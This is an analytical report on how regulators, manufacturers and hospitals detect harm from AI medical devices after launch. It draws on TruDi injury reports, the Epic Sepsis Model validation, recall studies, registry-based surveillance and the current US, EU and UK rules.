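The yearly rate of reports rose about ninefold, far more than chance would explain. In most of the injury reports, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for instruments inside patients' heads. One patient reportedly leaked fluid from around the brain, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull.

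Blaming the AI would still require information that the reports don't contain:

- The number of operations. If surgeons used TruDi in 1,000 operations a year at first and 9,000 a year later, the rate per operation would have barely changed. A new product's sales often grow quickly in its first years.
- Reporting habits. Surgeons may be more willing to report a problem once they have heard of others. In 2023, Acclarent wrote to customers about a software fault and asked them to report any further problems, which could have raised the count by itself.
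- Lawsuits. A claim can prompt a report about an old injury, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident. Morgan & Morgan's *TruDi Navigation System Lawsuits*, a page from a law firm looking for clients, encourages patients to get in touch even if they aren't sure that TruDi was to blame. Publicity of this kind could raise later counts.
- Other changes to the product, the surgeons who used it or the patients they treated.

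At least one other change is on record. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) describes a version of the software that displayed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. The listed risks include leaking brain fluid and damage to the base of the skull, the same kinds of injury that appear in the reports. The FDA lists the cause as a change in software design but doesn't say whether the AI was involved. The recall covered 141 systems, which is a rare clue to how many were in use, but it doesn't show how many there were in 2019 or how often surgeons used them.

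It is also unclear whether the AI controls the function that allegedly failed. Acclarent said the machine learning identifies parts of a patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest path between two points. Instrument tracking could be a separate part of the software, in which case it could fail even if the AI worked as intended. But adding the AI might have disturbed the tracking. If data from the operations was kept, engineers could investigate this by running it through the old and new versions of the software.

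Two patients who had strokes after operations in 2022 and 2023 are suing in Texas. Both allege that the surgery damaged an artery supplying the brain and that TruDi's AI contributed. One suit calls the product "arguably safer" before the change. Another allegation is that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify these claims. The same surgeon used the system in both operations, so the two cases are weaker evidence about the device than two unrelated cases would be.

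Acclarent denies the allegations and says that it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury. Integra is right that a report can establish very little, and the FDA also cautions that reports alone can't be used to assign blame. For the same reason, the reports can't be used to clear the AI. A company can usually find out how many systems it has sold and which version each one runs, so Integra can probably supply some of the missing figures more easily than the patients or the FDA.

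Even if the AI did cause these injuries, they would be easier to report than a slow rise in sepsis deaths, because a surgeon who punctures a patient's skull knows that something has gone wrong and which device was in use. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. Only about 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

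People can disagree even about individual errors. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the other reports to problems displaying the data. Someone with only the reports can't tell who is right.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

A model's weakness can be found without incident reports, as it was with the Epic Sepsis Model. By 2021, hundreds of American hospitals were using the first version. Epic supplied it as part of its health-record software, without FDA clearance, so the studies above did not cover it. Epic had reported an AUC as high as 0.83.

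Wong, Ötles and colleagues independently tested Epic's sepsis model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), comparing its scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The AUC was 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis.

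No doctor could have discovered this weakness from one patient. Researchers found it only by combining thousands of cases, which they could do because the hospital had kept both the scores and the outcomes.

Part of the gap between Michigan's figure and Epic's may come from how each measured accuracy. When the Michigan team also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80. But doctors may already have recognised the illness by then, which makes a high score less useful. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that successful treatment of flagged patients may also account for some of the gap.

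The evaluation covered a single period of less than a year and didn't test for a decline, though people sometimes cite it as an example of a model getting worse. The model may have been equally weak when it was installed. The team also measured only its predictions, not whether the alerts changed the number of deaths.

Epic has since replaced the model, so the 2021 results are a poor guide to the software that hospitals use today. In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that the company had changed the model's inputs and its definition of when sepsis begins, and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. In the 2026 evaluation, when the second version was set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of its alerts were correct. The first version had caught 33% of cases at Michigan, with 12% of its alerts correct. The new version looks better, although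 the two studies covered different hospitals and may have counted sepsis differently.

### What recalls add

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than a report, because the manufacturer has decided that the product needs correcting. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 (4.8%), typically about 15 months after authorisation. The team checked whether each device appeared in MAUDE or in field safety notices (manufacturers' public warnings) from 18 European countries.

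| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| MAUDE and European notices | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

Devices with a report or notice were much more likely to be recalled, so these sources carry some information. But about half of the recalled devices, 22 of 43, had neither. Similarly, in Lin and colleagues' sample, 26 of the 40 recalled devices had no report in MAUDE. Some reports and notices may also have come after a recall rather than before it, since Ren and colleagues counted everything published up to the end of the study.

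Manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of devices with a published clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those whose documents didn't make this clear. The devices also differed in other ways, so we can't conclude from these rates that better testing prevents recalls. For example, products that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. After adjustment for such differences, devices with unclear documents had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the range of 0.84 to 3.52 is compatible with no difference.

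Most recalls are for faults that an engineer can identify. Lin and colleagues attribute 85 of the 113 recalls in their sample to software problems, such as wrong doses or lost scans. A few concerned accuracy, including one for low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis. Reuters cites a 2025 research letter that found 43% of recalls of AI devices came within a year of authorisation. This could mean that faults tend to appear early, or that people look for them mainly when a product is new. Either way, if nurses gradually stop responding to software that works as designed, its manufacturer is unlikely to recall it.

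### Few tests and few published plans

A hospital can't tell whether a model's benefit has shrunk if nobody originally measured it. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registers and medical journals for studies of every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial and 12 to posted results. Only three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

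The search could have missed studies that didn't name the device or that covered an earlier version, so the true number may be somewhat higher, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion. Lin and colleagues looked at a different source, the FDA's summaries of its decisions, and found patient outcomes reported for three of 691 devices and randomised trials for six. Most of these devices analyse medical images, and a scan-reading program can be useful even if no trial has counted deaths. But without an estimate of patient outcomes from the time of launch, investigators who suspect a slow decline years later have no baseline to compare with.

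*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) examined the public approval documents of 692 devices. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* reports that 9% of these documents included a prospective study for post-market surveillance. People often describe this finding less exactly, claiming that only 9% of AI devices have a plan for surveillance after launch, as Dolin and colleagues do in their argument for formal monitoring.

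The 9% measures what companies disclose. The share that actually monitor their products could be higher or lower, because a manufacturer might monitor its product carefully without mentioning this in the documents, or promise a study and never finish it. *The illusion of safety*, a report addressed to the FDA, makes the related complaint that manufacturers are responsible for surveillance but outsiders can see little of how they do it. *From Bench to Bedside* discusses draft FDA guidance from 2025 that would encourage manufacturers to have a monitoring plan.

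The FDA may also have less capacity to find problems itself. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one specialist unit were laid off or chose to leave in early 2025. The unit's work included checking whether devices performed worse over time. A government spokesperson told Reuters that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to other products and is still recruiting experts.

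### Why few reports do not show that a device is safe

The number of reports depends on three things:

Expected reports = number of uses × chance of harm per use × chance that someone reports the harm

Suppose surgeons use one device 10,000 times, it harms 10 patients, and they report three of those cases. Doctors use another device 100,000 times and it harms 1,000 patients, but they report only one case because the harm looks like ordinary illness. The second device has fewer reports, although it harmed a hundred times as many people and was ten times as likely to cause harm per use.

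Comparing the number of reports can also mislead because, as Babic and colleagues suggest, the companies with the most reports may simply be the most diligent about filing them. They also describe a patient-monitoring system with only two reports, both about failures to send emergency alerts to the right people. Nobody was seriously harmed, but the next failure could have killed someone.

Even a complete absence of reports is weak evidence. If people reported every harm, and there were no reports after n uses, we could be 95% confident that the chance of harm was below about 3/n. If they report only a share s of harms, the limit becomes

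3 / (n × s)

If staff at the twelve hospitals reported every death the alert caused, a year without reports would mean it had probably caused no more than three deaths. If they reported one such death in 100, that limit would rise to 300. If the alert caused all 78 of the first year's additional deaths in the original example, and staff reported one in 100, the chance of receiving no reports would be about 46%.

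For slow harm, the share of cases reported may be below one in 100, because staff would have to recognise that the alert was responsible for a death that looked like any other. An investigator can't calculate the true share from MAUDE, because it contains only reported cases. They would have to find the unreported deaths another way, which would make the reports unnecessary for detecting those deaths.

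## The data and duties that attribution needs

An investigator can only use the records that hospitals and manufacturers kept before anyone suspected a problem. Incident reports are no substitute for them.

### The minimum records

| Record | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| Dates when each site switched the model on or off, and every change of version or settings | Interrupted time series and staggered rollout designs have no reliable starting point |
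| Every score the model produced, including those that set off no alert | Threshold comparisons have no patients just below the threshold |
| The data the model received, and working copies of old versions | Engineers can't replay old cases |
| Whether staff saw each output, and what they did next | Nobody can tell staff tiring of the alert from a fault in the software |
| All eligible patients, whether or not the model flagged them or a coder recorded the disease | Extra mild cases can lower the death rate and hide harm |
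| Deaths after discharge as well as in hospital | A rise in hospice discharges looks like a benefit |
| A dated log of changes in staffing, protocols, laboratory tests and coding rules | An interrupted time series can credit or blame the model for another event |
| The same data from comparable sites or patients without the model | Difference-in-differences, synthetic controls and hold-out comparisons are impossible |

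The first of these records needs more than the vendor's version numbers, because a hospital can change what nurses see by adjusting the alarm threshold or the rule for muting alerts, without changing the version number.

Errors in recording which patients had the model also make harm harder to detect. Suppose the alert adds 1.2 percentage points to the death rate, but one in five patients recorded as having no alert actually had one. The measured difference shrinks to 0.96 points, and detecting it takes about 56% more patients.

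Hospitals can recover some of this information later. For example, a coding department can probably find out when a rule changed. But nobody can recover a score that the software never stored, and once every hospital has the alert, it is too late to keep a few without it for comparison.

### A precedent from heart procedures

Regulators already have a working example of surveillance that doesn't rely on reports. Doctors often treat blocked heart arteries through a tube inserted into an artery in the groin, and some then seal the hole with a closure device. *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety* (Resnic, Majithia and colleagues, 2017) tested one such device, the Mynx, using a national registry of heart procedures. The FDA helped to fund the work.

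Majithia, Matheny and colleagues, in *Impact of early surveillance on safety signal identification*, describe the method:

- The software estimated each patient's probability of getting a Mynx, called a propensity score, from 15 characteristics such as age, diabetes and kidney function.
- It matched each Mynx patient with someone who had almost the same score but had received a different closure device within six months of the same date.
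- Every quarter, it added the new data, matched the patients again and compared their complications.
- It raised an alert if the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero, after widening the interval to allow for repeated looks.

Among 73,124 Mynx patients, 1.2% had a complication such as serious bleeding, compared with 0.8% of the matched patients, a relative risk of 1.59 (1.42 to 1.78). The main alert came after nine months. Resnic and colleagues confirmed all the alerts in 48,992 later patients.

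Individual hospitals would have had little chance of noticing this. When Majithia and colleagues added earlier cases, they had 109,857 Mynx patients at 1,479 centres, or about 74 per centre over more than four years. The excess risk was 0.47 percentage points, or about one extra complication for every three centres.

With the earlier cases included, the alert would have come a year sooner. Majithia and colleagues estimate that a recall at that point might have avoided 952 to 1,035 complications. That seems too high, because there were only about 520 excess complications in the whole study. The estimate appears to count every complication after the alert, including those that patients would have had with another device. A recall could probably have prevented closer to 400.

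The study has other limits. The surveillance confirmed a problem with the Mynx that doctors already suspected, rather than discovering a new one. The registry didn't record exactly where doctors had punctured the artery, which could have differed between the groups, and it followed patients only until they left hospital. The comparison was also cumulative, so it was better suited to detecting a constant excess risk than a slow decline. If a device is harmless for three years and then starts to cause harm, the cumulative difference at the end of the fourth year is only about a quarter of the difference in that year alone.

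Software is harder to monitor this way. Each Mynx patient had a counterpart who received another device in the same months. A hospital usually switches on a sepsis alert for everyone, so the counterparts have to come from other hospitals, with different staff and record-keeping. An alert also can affect patients only through what staff do, whereas a closure device acts directly on the artery and its complications usually appear within days.

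Updates add to the difficulty. If the vendor changes the alert every quarter, the twelve hospitals treat only 3,000 sepsis patients while each version is in use. By the earlier calculation, detecting a steady harm of 1.2 points takes about 14,500 patients in each group. Analysts can pool versions that behave alike, but pooling could hide a harmful one.

The FDA has tried to build a wider system. In 2016 it funded NESTcc, which coordinates the use of routine health data to evaluate devices. NESTcc later chose the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton as a partner for an active surveillance programme.

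### What the rules require

Manufacturers' main duties as of December 2026 are as follows.

| Rules | Main duties after launch | In force for medical AI |
|---|---|---|
| US device rules | Report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and run a quality system that handles complaints | Yes |
| EU device rules | Follow a surveillance plan, report serious incidents, and report significant rises in lesser incidents or expected side effects | Yes |
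| EU AI Act | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the product's life, and make the system log events automatically | From 2 August 2028 |
| British device rules | Similar to the EU device rules | Since June 2025 |

None of these rules imposes a general duty to estimate what would have happened to patients without the model. Regulators can require follow-up studies of some devices, but those studies do not have to include that estimate.

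**United States.** In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. Its request, *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), contains questions about metrics, data sources, drift and what should trigger a closer look, but none about how to establish that a device caused a change in patients' outcomes. The closest question is about how clinicians' use of a device affects its performance over time.

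In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the kinds of monitoring under consideration, including repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of the output and watching for drift. The FDA also asked how manufacturers should detect changes that another company makes to the underlying model. Repeated benchmarks could reveal such a change, but they would not show whether nurses had stopped reading the output.

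The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. That trade-off would be bad for patients if the monitoring can't distinguish harm caused by the device from a change in case mix. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the FDA has suggested similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them.

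The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* creates no duties and leaves open whether its ideas would need new legal powers. Congress has ordered the FDA to report on what powers it needs to oversee AI devices after deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) suggests that formal policy could be months or years away.

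The FDA has hired ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in use. *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (Health Data Management, 2026) reports that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced the contract on 18 November. He did not give its value, a timetable or the names of any hospitals. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) adds that the project will analyse 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards, and that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027.

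Twelve months is short for detecting slow harm. By the earlier slope calculation, detecting a rise of 0.1 points a month in that time would require about 96 hospitals like the twelve, all using the same alert. Attributing the rise to the alert would also require comparison hospitals that don't use it. The project may not include any, because its announced aim is to measure how devices perform.

ECRI has also opened its voluntary reporting network to AI errors. In its survey of 124 people, mostly safety and quality managers, 31% said that in the past year they had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 35% weren't sure. If so many safety specialists can't tell whether they have seen an error, a new reporting channel will probably miss many of the same cases as MAUDE.

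Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer must report a serious incident if its device caused it or there is a reasonable possibility that it did. This causal test applies to one incident at a time, so it works better for a misplaced surgical instrument than for twelve extra sepsis deaths among 162. The duty to report rising trends is better suited to slow harm, but it depends on someone counting the incidents, and a rise could still come from sicker patients or better record-keeping.

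The AI Act's duties were due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but an amending law postponed them. That law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives the new date for medical devices as 2 August 2028. The law also lets the European Commission limit the duties where device rules already cover the same matters, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*.

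The Act's logging duty would supply some of the records needed for attribution, but companies and hospitals have to keep the logs for only six months unless another law or the system's purpose requires longer. At the twelve hospitals, the control chart would signal the decline about 16 months after it began. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months would by then have none from the first ten months of the decline.

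**United Kingdom.** Great Britain's 2024 post-market surveillance regulations, in force since 16 June 2025, require manufacturers to plan their surveillance, report serious incidents and look for rising trends. They therefore have much the same strengths and gaps as the EU device rules, which Northern Ireland follows. In *Sharp focus*, Harvey (2026) writes that Britain, the EU and the United States all moved more of their oversight of medical AI to after deployment during 2026, and warns that this will benefit patients only if someone enforces and funds the monitoring.

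### Who should monitor, and who should pay

Manufacturers told the FDA that it needs no new system for AI. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes two trade associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, which argue that quality rules already require companies to gather feedback, handle complaints and correct faulty products. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, added that companies already study device logs. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce accepts controls after launch but wants them to be proportionate to each device's risk.

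The manufacturers are right that a second set of paperwork could add cost without adding information. But complaints, like incident reports, depend on somebody noticing a problem. Lenz also points out that under current American quality rules, a design change triggers new testing after release, but drift can occur without a design change. A company could therefore follow its quality system while its product became less beneficial.

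Hospitals want vendors to take responsibility for monitoring. The American Hospital Association (2025) told the FDA that hospitals often can't see how a model works, and that small and rural hospitals may lack the staff to monitor one. It asked the FDA to set monitoring standards for vendors and to add details such as drift to incident reports, while keeping the burden on hospitals low.

The point about small hospitals is fair, but vendors can't do the work alone. A vendor knows when it changed the software, but only the hospital knows whether a nurse read the alert, what treatment followed and whether the patient survived. The association also says that many small hospitals have not adopted AI tools. Those hospitals could be useful comparison sites if somebody paid for their data collection and their outcomes had been following trends similar to those at hospitals that use the tools.

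The association also wants the FDA to exempt software that supports a clinician's decision and lets the clinician check its reasoning. American law does not treat such software as a medical device. An exemption would save hospitals money but could leave influential software outside any monitoring standard. The first Epic Sepsis Model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance.

The closure device case is evidence that active surveillance can work. Majithia and colleagues argue that surveillance should start early in a product's life, and that investigators should decide in advance how large a risk calls for action. A higher death rate might justify acting on weaker evidence than a higher rate of minor bleeding would. But their system relied on a registry that already covered about 90% of the relevant procedures. Professional societies sponsored the registry, and hospitals entered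 the data. No comparable registry records which patients a sepsis alert flagged.

It would be sensible for vendors to supply the version history, hospitals to supply exposure and outcome data, and an independent body to match the patients. A single hospital has too few patients to do the matching, and a vendor has a financial interest in the result. Vendors could pay much of the cost through a fee on sales, with public money for small hospitals and comparison sites. The fee would probably raise prices for hospitals, so they would still bear some of the cost.
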